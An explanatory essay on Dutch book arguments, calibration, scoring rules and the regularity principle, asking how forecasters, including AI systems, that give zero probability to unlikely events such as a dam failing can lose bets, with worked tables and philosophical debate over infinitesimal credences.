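# Can AI forecasters and agents be exploited for being too certain about unlikely events?

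## Betting prices, Dutch books and calibration

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. Weather services, bookmakers, insurers and AI systems all produce such forecasts, and some AI systems also act on them. A forecaster is too certain about an unlikely event when it gives the event a probability of 0, or one much closer to 0 than the facts warrant. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have studied faulty probabilities by asking how much a bettor could win from someone who holds them. If the probabilities contradict one another, the bettor can win money whatever happens. If they are consistent but wrong about the world, the bettor wins only when events turn out a certain way.

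Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, gives a probability of 0 to a particular dam failing next year. A ticket that pays $1 if the dam fails is then worth nothing to the forecaster, so it offers to give such tickets away. A stranger takes 1,000 of them. No money changes hands if the dam holds, but if it fails, the forecaster owes $1,000 and has received nothing for the risk. Something seems wrong with the offer, but it is not obvious what, because the forecaster is not certain to lose and will not lose at all if it really does know that the dam will hold.

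### Credences as prices

A credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a statement. The theory of betting turns credences into prices. A forecaster with credence *q* in an event values a ticket that pays a stake *S* if the event happens, and nothing otherwise, at *qS*. It will buy the ticket at that price and will equally well sell it, and the other party chooses which. The net payoffs are these:

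| | Buyer of the ticket | Seller of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | *S* − *qS* | *qS* − *S* |
| Event does not happen | −*qS* | *qS* |

The forecaster considers the bet fair because the buyer's average payoff, computed with the forecaster's credence *q*, is *q*(*S* − *qS*) + (1 − *q*)(−*qS*) = 0. For the dam tickets, *q* = 0, so the seller collects nothing and may owe *S*. A forecaster who is certain that an event will happen has *q* = 1 and pays *S* for a ticket that can return at most *S*.

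Equating credences with prices is an idealisation, and the philosopher Alan Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008) lists several cases where it fails. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at odds that do not match any credence. The value of two bets together may differ from the sum of their separate values. And a forecaster that states a probability has not thereby agreed to bet at that price. Prices match credences most closely when a forecaster must post prices and honour them, and the stakes are small enough that losing a dollar matters about as much as winning one.

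### The Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair at the forecaster's own prices but together lose it money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey noted the possibility in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he did so only in passing, which has left room for a long dispute about what it was supposed to prove. In *La prévision* (1937), Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them coherent when no Dutch book against them exists. R. Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), attributed the term "dutch book" to professional bookmakers, who have to avoid such books to stay in business.

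The Dutch book theorem states that if a forecaster's betting prices break any of three rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the forecaster a loss. The rules are that no probability is negative, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

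Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A bettor sells the forecaster one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it does not.

| | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| No rain | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

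The forecaster has paid $1.10 for a pair of tickets that returns exactly $1. With stakes of $10,000 a ticket, the loss is $1,000. The loss per dollar staked can measure how incoherent the prices are. If the credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 90 cents and collected $1. In both cases, the bettor can profit from the prices alone, without a view about the weather.

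Zeros can produce a sure loss in the same way. Suppose the dam can fail in five ways, no two of which can happen together. The forecaster considers them one at a time and gives each a credence of 0, but gives failure in general a credence of 0.03. A bettor takes a free ticket on each of the five from the forecaster and sells it a ticket on failure in general for 3 cents. If the dam fails, the dollar the forecaster owes on one specific ticket cancels the dollar it collects on the general one. If the dam holds, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the 3 cents either way. The loss comes from the disagreement between the zeros and the 0.03, so this Dutch book would not exist if the forecaster had also given failure in general a credence of 0.

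That last remark relies on the converse theorem, which is that when betting prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without it, the Dutch book theorem would be a poor reason to obey the rules, since people who obey them might be just as exposed to a guaranteed loss. Hájek makes a comparison with mortality. Everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to keep the rule, because people who keep it will die too. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Lehman proved the converse theorem independently.

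With a finite list of outcomes, each bet at a coherent forecaster's prices has an average payoff of zero, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. Any finite bundle of such bets therefore also averages zero. A bundle that lost the forecaster money in every outcome would have a negative average, so the forecaster must break even or come out ahead in at least one outcome.

A forecaster that is open to a Dutch book will not necessarily lose money. It can decline to bet, and an opponent who took the opposite side of every bet in the rain example would give it a sure gain of 10 cents. For reasons like these, many philosophers, following a hint in Ramsey, treat the sure loss as a symptom. They think the underlying fault is that the forecaster values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a version of this reading and adds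 that the fault is internal to the forecaster, because an opponent can work out the losing bets from its credences alone, without knowing more about the facts than the forecaster does.

Full coherence is a standard for reasoners with unlimited power to calculate, because any price below 1 on a provable mathematical statement breaks the second rule, as does any price above 0 on a refutable one. A forecaster with credence 0.5 that some 300-digit number is prime is therefore open to a sure loss against anyone who has done the computation, even though 0.5 might be a sensible credence for a forecaster that has not.

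### Why total certainty is coherent

In a race with ten horses, the most dogmatic forecaster possible is certain that one horse, say horse 7, will win. It gives credence 1 to any statement about the winner that is true if horse 7 wins, such as "an odd-numbered horse wins", and credence 0 to any other, such as "horse 3 or horse 4 wins".

These credences obey all three rules. None is negative. A statement that must be true is true when horse 7 wins, so it gets 1. Of two events that exclude each other, at most one includes a win for horse 7, so their credences add correctly, as 0 + 0 = 0 or 1 + 0 = 1. By the converse theorem, there is no Dutch book against this forecaster. This also follows without the theorem, because if horse 7 wins, every ticket the forecaster bought for $1 pays $1 and every ticket it gave away pays nothing, so it breaks even whatever bets it made.

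All of this holds even if horse 7 is lame. If horse 3 wins, the forecaster loses on every ticket it sold on horse 3 and every ticket it bought on horse 7, and the bettor decides how many tickets that is. Coherence only constrains how credences fit together, so a forecaster can be coherent while giving one horse a probability of 1 and every other horse a probability of 0.

Hájek explains that even a bookie who knows the result of a race cannot guarantee the forecaster a loss in every possible outcome. The bookie can take the forecaster's money in the actual outcome, but the same bets would have broken even if the race had gone as the forecaster expected. The bookie wins by knowing about horses, whereas a Dutch book against the rain forecaster requires no knowledge of the weather. This is the main reason to distinguish inconsistency from mistaken certainty.

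### Three ways to lose

"Exploitable" can therefore mean at least three things, and an argument that establishes one of them often gets credit for another.

| Kind of loss | Example | What the bettor must know | When the forecaster loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss (Dutch book) | Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain | The prices | In every outcome |
| Possible loss with no possible gain (weak Dutch book) | Free tickets on the dam's failure | The prices, and that failure is possible | Only if the dam fails |
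| Expected loss | Tickets on the dam's failure at a tenth of a cent, when its true probability is 0.02 | That the true probability is above the price | On average, over many such bets |

The offer of free dam tickets belongs in the middle row because the forecaster can break even or lose, but cannot gain. Hájek calls such a set of bets a semi-Dutch book. Some philosophers think that being open to one is already a defect, and they would add a rule, called regularity, that reserves probability 0 for the impossible. *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* identifies the extra axiom that this stricter test of fairness requires and calls it "highly controversial". One source of the controversy is that an omniscient being would give credence 0 to everything that is not going to happen, and would give away tickets on all of it. It would be open to countless semi-Dutch books and, as Hájek observes,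 "none the worse for it".

Expected loss depends on the true probability of the event as well as the forecaster's prices. For most practical purposes, we can treat that probability as the event's frequency among similar cases. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster sells $1 tickets at price *q*, it loses *p* − *q* per ticket on average. If dams like this one fail in 2 years out of 100, each free ticket costs the forecaster 2 cents on average, and the stranger's 1,000 tickets cost it $20. In almost every year the forecaster loses nothing, but occasionally it loses $1,000.

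Suppose the forecaster raises its credence that the dam will fail from 0 to 0.001 and sells the 1,000 tickets for $1 in total. This removes the weak Dutch book, because the forecaster gains $1 if the dam holds, but its expected loss falls only from $20 to $19. A forecaster can therefore avoid credences of zero and still be badly wrong, with almost the same expected loss.

A sure loss is also an expected loss, whatever the true probabilities are. A weak Dutch book brings an expected loss only if the bad outcome has a true probability above zero, which is why the omniscient being has no expected loss. Philosophers have generally treated a sure loss as the clearest sign of irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew about credences that ignore known chances, doubts that a merely expected loss reveals any inconsistency in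 the loser. But an expected loss can be worse than a sure one. Hájek compares surely losing a penny, which anyone would prefer, with a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

### Calibration and scoring

Nobody can usually observe the true probability of a single event, but we can compare many forecasts with how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if these agree, so that about 1% of the events it gives a 1% chance happen. If 40 out of 1,000 such events happen, the forecaster is too certain that they won't. A bettor who notices this pattern doesn't need to know anything about any particular event to profit from it. If each ticket pays $1 when its event happens, the bettor can buy every ticket the forecaster offers at 1 cent and expect to make 3 cents on each for as long as the pattern lasts.

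Coherence does not guarantee calibration. The forecaster who backs horse 7 is coherent but may be badly miscalibrated over a season of races. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

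Calibration is both strict and hard to test at probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster that assigns a probability of 0 to a set of events is perfectly calibrated on them only if none of them happens, so a single occurrence shows that the forecast was wrong. But a record with no occurrences is weak evidence that 0 was right. If the forecaster assigns 0 to 300 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is still about a 5% probability that none of them happens. If each event has a 0.1% chance, it takes about 3,000 forecasts to bring that probability down to 5%.

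A scoring rule gives each forecast a score, and the scores are then averaged. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *q* and the result, (*q* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. Both are also "proper", meaning that a forecaster expects its best average score from reporting its credences honestly. The logarithmic score can penalize a confident miss far more heavily, because it has no upper limit, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

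| Probability given to the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

A forecaster that says 0 about an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, compared with 0.98 if it had said 1%. Across 1,000 questions, that difference changes the average by only about 0.00002. Under the logarithmic score, a single such miss makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. The infinite score corresponds to ruin in betting, because a gambler who divides an entire fortune among the possible outcomes in proportion to credence puts nothing on an outcome with credence 0 and loses everything if it occurs.

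In the dam example, the penalty for overconfidence depends heavily on how it is measured. If the true probability is 0.02, a forecaster that says 0 does worse than one that says 0.02 by an average of only 0.0004 on the Brier score, which is the square of the error. That difference would be too small to detect in most forecasting contests. On the logarithmic score, its average penalty is infinitely worse. If it sells bets at its stated probability, it loses an average of 2 cents on each $1 ticket, and its total loss grows with the number of tickets the other side can take.

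## The view that certainty about a possible event is always a defect

Whether the free dam tickets lose money on average depends on how often dams fail. Some philosophers and statisticians think offering them is a mistake however often dams fail. They accept regularity, the principle that reserves probability 0 for what is impossible and therefore probability 1 for what must be true. They defend it with an argument about betting and stronger arguments about learning.

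Whether certainty breaks the rule depends on what "possible" means. Weng Hong Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* compares several readings. Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap, who worked out the rule between the 1950s and the 1970s, counted anything as possible that logic does not exclude. Robert Stalnaker counted only what is compatible with everything the agent knows. If you know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, you may be certain of it on Stalnaker's reading but not on the logical one. An even looser reading counts anything as possible unless the agent is already certain it is false. Tang points out that nobody could break the rule on that reading, because becoming certain of something would make the certainty permissible. Defenders of regularity therefore need a standard of possibility that doesn't depend on the forecaster's opinions. On the logical reading, the dam's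 failure is possible even if the forecaster has ruled it out.

### The bet that can only lose

In 1955 Shimony proposed a stricter test for betting prices than de Finetti's. Ian Hacking quotes the definition in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). An agent fails the test if someone can choose the stakes so that the agent "can at best lose nothing" and loses money in at least one possible outcome. Such a set of bets is called a weak Dutch book. Shimony called prices that pass the test "coherent" and Kemeny called them "strictly fair", but Carnap's term, "strictly coherent", is the one that lasted. Flaminio's *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* states the requirement from the bookmaker's side: if the bookmaker can lose money on a set of bets, the bookmaker must also be able to make money on it.

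The free dam tickets fail this test. So does any ticket that pays $100 if an event E happens and that an agent sells for nothing because it is certain E will not happen. Refusing to sell is never worse than selling, and it leaves the agent $100 better off if E happens. Decision theorists say that refusing weakly dominates selling.

With a finite list of outcomes, a coherent agent is open to a weak Dutch book if and only if it gives some outcome a credence of 0. Shimony proved one direction and Kemeny the other. The agent's credences in outcomes 1 to *n* are *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, which add up to 1.

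Suppose first that some outcome *k* has *p*ₖ = 0. The agent will sell tickets on *k* for nothing. This exposes it to a weak Dutch book, in which it loses money if *k* happens and breaks even otherwise.

Now suppose that every credence is above 0. Take any bundle of bets at the agent's prices and let *g*ᵢ be the agent's total payoff if outcome *i* occurs. Every bet at those prices averages zero by the agent's own credences, so

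*p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*g*ₙ = 0.

If the bundle can lose money, some *g*ₖ is negative. Since *p*ₖ is positive, *p*ₖ*g*ₖ is also negative, so another term must be positive for the sum to be zero. The agent therefore gains in some outcome, and the bundle is not a weak Dutch book. But when *p*ₖ is 0, *p*ₖ*g*ₖ is 0 however large the loss is, so no gain in another outcome has to offset it.

Philosophers agree on the mathematics but dispute whether being open to a weak Dutch book is a fault. Defenders of regularity say that there is no reason to make the free sale and some reason not to. Hájek offers the certain agent a reply. It can grant that the losing outcome is logically possible and say that this does not trouble it, because it is fully confident that the outcome will not occur. The reply is consistent. Unlike the forecaster who priced rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5, the certain agent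 has not put two values on the same thing. Shimony's argument therefore needs the further principle that a rational agent never regards a weakly dominated option as acceptable. Even someone who accepts the principle could keep assigning zero probability to some possible events and decline every bet that seems merely fair.

Tang also finds a gap in the argument. It assumes that if E is possible, the agent could lose the bet, but this is not always so. Your existence is not a truth of logic, yet you cannot lose a bet that you exist, because you must exist to make it. An omniscient being cannot lose a bet either. Tang would therefore allow credence 1 in a statement only if we can rule out, without consulting experience, that the agent holds that credence and is wrong. The revised rule permits certainty about one's own existence and exempts the omniscient being, which was a problem for the original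 rule. It still forbids certainty that the dam will hold, since a forecaster can be certain of that and mistaken. This seems a clear improvement, and it preserves almost everything the defenders of regularity wanted.

### Zeros that nobody has stated

A forecaster can rule something out without assigning it a probability of zero. In a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), Richard Pettigrew considers someone who has credences in only two statements, for example that tomorrow will be rainy and that tomorrow will be both rainy and hot. If both credences are 0.5, no probability is left for rain without heat. But the person has not assigned a credence to rain without heat, so nobody can ask them for free tickets on it, and Shimony's argument does not apply.

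Forecasts rounded to the nearest percent can easily imply certainty about a possible event. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance that a dam will fail and a 3% chance that it will fail in an earthquake, the two forecasts together imply a zero chance that it will fail from any other cause.

Pettigrew's wider version of regularity rules out such credences. It requires that someone's credences can be extended to a complete, coherent set in which nothing possible gets 0. To support this rule, he needs a weak Dutch book against anyone who breaks it, and he offers two ways to get one.

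One way is to strengthen the premise that links credences to bets. The ordinary premise, which he calls Ramsey's Thesis, is that an agent may bet at the prices set by its credences. Under the stronger thesis, the agent may also bet on a statement in which it has no credence, provided that every coherent way of filling in the missing credences gives that statement the same number. Every coherent way gives 0 to rain without heat, so the person may sell tickets on it for nothing.

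The stronger thesis assumes a lot. Coherent credences give probability 1 to every provable statement. So if some 300-digit number is prime, the thesis implies that anyone may pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, even someone who has no idea whether it is. This is unobjectionable for an ideal reasoner, but other people may never have noticed what their credences imply, and the thesis treats that implication as a settled opinion. Someone who learns that their credences leave no room for a cool rainy day may well lower one of them and keep the tickets. In doing so, they concede that their original credences were faulty, which supports Pettigrew's conclusion, but their response also suggests that they were never willing to make the bad bet.

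The other way uses only the credences the person has. If both are 0.5, the person will accept £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot.

| | Ticket sold on rain | Ticket bought on rain and heat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and heat | −£5 | +£5 | £0 |
| Rain without heat | −£5 | −£5 | −£10 |
| No rain | +£5 | −£5 | £0 |

Pettigrew proves that suitable bets exist whenever the credences break the wider rule. For example, on a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in rain with heat on the other, the three kinds of day are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). De Finetti showed that the coherent credences are the points in the triangle with these corners, including its edges. The point (0.5, 0.5) is on the edge between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it is an average of those two corners, with no weight on the third,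 which is rain without heat. Stakes chosen at right angles to that edge break even at its two ends and lose at the third corner. For a point in the triangle's interior, any set of stakes that can lose can also win. For events that can be true to a degree, Flaminio similarly proves that the strictly coherent prices are exactly those in the interior of the coherent region.

This second route is better because it does not attribute unformed opinions to anyone. It needs two bets where Shimony needed one, so it assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of their separate values, which is easy to grant when the stakes are £10. Both routes still depend on some version of Ramsey's Thesis. Critics of the thesis say that an agent should pay whatever price maximises its expected utility, which often differs from the price the thesis sets. One reply, which Pettigrew (2018) suggests in *On the Expected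 Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, is to read the thesis as only permitting an agent to pay that price. An agent with a credence of 0 may then sell the bet for nothing, but is not required to.

### Evidence that cannot move a zero

The argument from learning does not need a bettor. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis both gave it in 1980. It assumes that an agent learns by conditioning, which means that on learning some evidence D, it replaces its credence in E with

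*P*(E given D) = *P*(E and D) / *P*(D).

"E and D" cannot be more probable than E alone. If *P*(E) = 0, then *P*(E and D) = 0, and the new credence is 0 divided by *P*(D), which is 0. The same happens with every later piece of evidence. By the same reasoning, a credence of 1 stays at 1. Lewis concluded that someone who started with such credences would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence.

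*Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) describes a drunk who claims he can predict coin tosses and gets ten out of ten right. Suppose he is always right if the claim is true and right half the time if it is false. Each correct call is then twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and ten in a row are 1,024 times as likely. The table shows how far an unbroken run of correct calls moves three observers who start with different credences in the claim.

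| Starting credence | After 10 correct calls | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.999999 |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forty tosses are enough to bring the observer who began at one in a trillion to about even odds, but the observer who began at 0 will stay at 0 however many tosses follow.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid credences of 0 or 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in August 1650, "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *Cromwell's Rule* (2009) reports an exception for statements that are true or false by logic. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the Moon is made of green cheese. A coherent agent that gives this a probability of 0 will not change its mind even if armies of astronauts return with green cheese. Statistics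 How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's recommendation to leave "a little probability" for it.

An agent that assigns an event zero probability can still respond to evidence in a way that follows the rules of probability. Suppose the dam forecaster receives an alarm from a sensor in the wall. It had thought an alarm was possible, but only from a faulty sensor, so it becomes certain that this sensor is faulty. If a second sensor also sounds an alarm, the forecaster concludes that both are faulty.

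The proof has a loophole, because the formula divides by *P*(D) and so applies only to evidence that the agent had given some positive probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that on other accounts of conditional probability, such as Karl Popper's, an agent can learn something to which it had given probability 0, and its credence in E can then rise to any value. Easwaran argues that if agents can learn such things, a zero need not be permanent, and if they cannot, refusing to believe them is hardly stubborn. This argument works well for claims that nobody could check, such as that the exact centre of a dart hit an exact line, but it seems much weaker for the dam. Any sensible forecaster has given some probability in advance to cracks, alarms and engineers' reports, so none of them can raise the credence above 0, though together they would persuade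 almost anyone else.

Regularity has an awkward relationship with conditioning, however. An agent that conditions on D ends up with credence 1 in D, so it breaks the rule the first time it learns anything. Once the alarm has sounded, it will give away tickets on the alarm not having sounded. Hájek reports that the philosopher John Earman took this to reveal a serious problem inside Bayesianism, the view that rational agents have credences and update them by conditioning. Lewis avoided the problem by requiring regularity only of an agent's starting credences, before it has any evidence. Another way out is a rule due to Richard Jeffrey, on which evidence might raise the credence in D only to 0.99. The new credence in E is then

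0.99 × *P*(E given D) + 0.01 × *P*(E given not D).

This rule keeps every uncertain credence strictly between 0 and 1. But a credence of 0 stays at 0, because both conditional probabilities are 0, so the charge of dogmatism still applies.

Regularity is also difficult in practice, because it requires a positive probability for every combination of statements that logic allows, and a hundred yes-or-no statements can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only an ideal reasoner could manage this, and cites Cooper's 1990 proof that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. Greco proposes instead that limited agents first construct a small model of their situation and then use probabilities within it. Such a model leaves out most possibilities, and on this view an open-minded agent is one that constructs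 its models well. If that is right, the proof about zeros still holds within each model, but an agent that can replace its model can learn in a way that conditioning does not allow.

### How far away certainty is

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) makes a related argument by changing the scale on which probability is measured. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Yudkowsky uses decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20 decibels, which raises the total to −20, a credence of about 0.01.

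| Credence | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.502 | 1.008 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.503 | 1.012 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 | infinite | infinity |

On this scale, the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10, even though the second pair is much closer together on the ordinary scale. Certainty is infinitely far from any other credence, so an agent that starts out uncertain cannot become certain by collecting a finite amount of evidence. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that anyone who is infinitely certain of a fact after finitely many observations of finite strength must have been infinitely certain before making any.

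The argument assumes that each piece of evidence has finite weight, which is false if an observation is impossible on one of the hypotheses. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, provided that the observer is certain it is black and a swan. Defenders of regularity deny that observers are ever entitled to that certainty. The physicist Sean Carroll, whom Greco quotes, says that no piece of data is ever impossible, whatever the truth is, because even careful experiments are prone to error. That is very plausible, but it applies regularity to observations, so the argument from logarithms gives no independent reason for regularity to someone who already rejects it for observations.

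Changing the scale also does not alter the axioms of probability, which require a credence of 1 in "it will rain or it will not". So if we took Yudkowsky's title literally and banned 0 and 1, we would create a sure loss in order to avoid a possible one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that probability theorists would have to rederive every theorem that relies on a complete set of possibilities adding up to 1. He answers that the six faces of a real die do not quite exhaust the possibilities, because it might land on its edge or be struck by a meteor. But "one of the six faces, or something else" does exhaust them. Lindley's exception for logical truths avoids this problem without changing the advice about dams and moons.

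The axioms also allow a credence of 0 in the dam's failure. The logarithmic scale measures evidence, and no finite amount of evidence would justify that credence. But ticket prices follow the ordinary probability scale, so the logarithmic scale does not measure what the credence costs in a bet. A forecaster that goes from 0.00001 to 0 moves an infinite distance in decibels, but lowers its price for a ticket that pays $1 if the dam fails by only a thousandth of a cent.

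## The view that certainty about remote events is coherent and often harmless

Critics of regularity say that a credence of 0 in a possible event is not irrational in itself, and that some agents cannot avoid having one. If lowering a credence from 0.00001 to 0 barely changes the price of a ticket, it is hard to see why a principle of rationality should forbid it. These critics can still think the dam forecaster is wrong about the dam.

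### More outcomes than probabilities

Suppose the forecaster has to predict the exact height of the water behind the dam at noon tomorrow, which could be any number of metres between 40 and 50, to infinitely many decimal places. Regularity requires a positive credence in every one of these levels, which ordinary probabilities cannot provide. At most *n* levels can have a probability of 1/*n* or more, because any more would add up to over 1. Every positive number is at least 1/*n* for some whole number *n*, so we could list all the levels with positive probability, starting with those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, contains every point of an interval, so some levels are missing from the list, and these all have probability 0. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) proves a general version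 for any set of outcomes too large to list.

If the possible outcomes are only countably infinite, like the whole numbers, the forecaster can give every one a positive credence. For example, it can assign 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. But it cannot treat all the outcomes as equally likely.

The best case for harmless certainty is a forecast that a quantity will not land on one exact level. Suppose the quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. A band one *n*th as wide as the range then has probability 1/*n*. The exact level lies inside such bands however narrow they get, so its probability is 0. A forecaster that gives away a ticket paying a fixed sum if the quantity lands on that level can lose money, but its expected loss is zero.

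Defenders of regularity can reply that nobody settles a bet on an exact level. A gauge that reads to the nearest centimetre has 1,001 possible readings between 40 and 50 metres, and a forecaster can give each a positive credence. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, grants that instruments return a value with a margin of error, but points out that statisticians, economists and roboticists all use models in which an agent learns exact values. Easwaran adds that some physical constants presumably have exact values that we do not know. Someone who uses only ordinary real numbers for credences and refuses to give any such value a credence of 0 must say that a rational agent either assigns no credence at all to most of them or has already ruled them out, which is hard to believe. The objection defeats regularity as a rule for every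 set of outcomes, but not for finite sets such as "the dam fails" and "the dam holds".

### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis and Skyrms answered the problem of exact points by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. No real number fits that description, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson proved that there are consistent number systems, called the hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and otherwise obey the usual laws of arithmetic. His proof adds a symbol *c* to the theory of the real numbers, along with the statements "*c* is greater than 0", "*c* is less than 1/2", "*c* is less than 1/3" and so on. For any finite set of these statements, some real number satisfies them all. A theorem of logic then guarantees a number system in which *c* satisfies every statement at once. In 1969, Allen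 Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used such numbers to give every point on an interval a positive probability.

Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that infinitesimals do not help with a coin that someone tosses forever. A fair coin could land heads every time, so regularity requires a positive probability for that outcome. Suppose someone tosses one coin every second starting at second 1, and another every second starting at second 2. Consider three events:

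- *A*: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- *A*′: the first coin lands heads on every toss from second 2 onwards.
- *B*: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

*A* requires everything that *A*′ requires and one more head, so *P*(*A*) = ½*P*(*A*′). *A* and *B* are both complete runs of heads from a fair coin, and it should not matter when the run starts, so *P*(*A*) = *P*(*B*). *B* and *A*′ are runs of heads over exactly the same seconds, so *P*(*B*) = *P*(*A*′). Combining these equations gives *P*(*A*) = ½*P*(*A*), which is true only if *P*(*A*) = 0. The same algebra applies if probabilities can be infinitesimal.

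In *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, Howson (2019) replies that two of the events Williamson equates do not have the same structure, and that a more careful version of the argument also fails. *A*′ and *B* differ because the first coin can produce *A*′ in two ways, with heads or tails at second 1, while the second coin can produce *B* in only one. A defender of infinitesimals can therefore give *A* and *B* the same infinitesimal probability and *A*′ twice as much. The drawback is that two fair coins then have different chances of landing heads throughout the same seconds because someone tossed one of them once beforehand.

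Easwaran thinks this shows that infinitesimals draw too many distinctions. *A*′ seems more likely than *A*, since it happens whenever *A* does and in one other case, but *B* does not seem more or less likely than either. No assignment of numbers can match all three judgements, because if *A*′ has a higher number than *A*, then *B*'s number must differ from at least one of theirs. Easwaran would give all three events probability 0 and also count one event as more likely than another if it includes all of the other's outcomes and more. This seems the better description, and it does not need infinitesimals.

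Regularity also runs into trouble when there are too many possible outcomes. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, points out that Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction covers the points of an ordinary interval, while Lewis wanted regularity over all possible worlds, which he believed to be far more numerous. Alexander Pruss has proved that regularity fails whenever the outcomes outnumber the values available as probabilities. Hájek describes an "arms race" in which defenders of regularity add numbers and critics add outcomes, and Pruss's result implies that the critics can always add enough outcomes to win. A defender could choose the number system after seeing the outcomes. Hájek objects that the standard theory fixes the possible values first and that it is unclear how probabilities would add up otherwise, but a forecaster working on one particular problem might reasonably ignore that objection.

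Easwaran also asks what could make an agent's credence one infinitesimal rather than another. If physical facts settle every agent's credences, and ordinary real numbers can describe those facts completely, then there must be a function from real numbers to credences. But the standard axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, cannot prove that any function from real numbers to infinitesimals of Robinson's kind exists. So if those axioms can prove that the function linking brains to credences exists, nobody has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary statement. Easwaran accepts that the assumptions about physics and the mind may be false, but says that defenders need a better reason to reject them than wanting to save regularity.

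Replacing zero with an infinitesimal makes little difference to a bettor. Prices are never infinitesimal, so a forecaster with an infinitesimal credence that the dam will fail considers any positive price for a bet on failure too high. It won't give the bet away, as a forecaster with zero credence might, but it will gladly sell it for a thousandth of a cent. An infinitesimal credence is also nearly as hard to raise as a credence of zero. If the drunk who claims to predict coin tosses makes ten correct calls, a very small credence in his claim grows by a factor of about 1,024, but 1,024 times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal probability could make his claim believable. Infinitesimals therefore satisfy regularity without providing the openness to evidence that was the best reason for wanting it.

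### Learning makes agents certain

Conditioning makes an agent certain of its evidence, so the agent breaks regularity whenever that evidence could have been false. Rescorla concludes that anyone sympathetic to conditioning should reject regularity.

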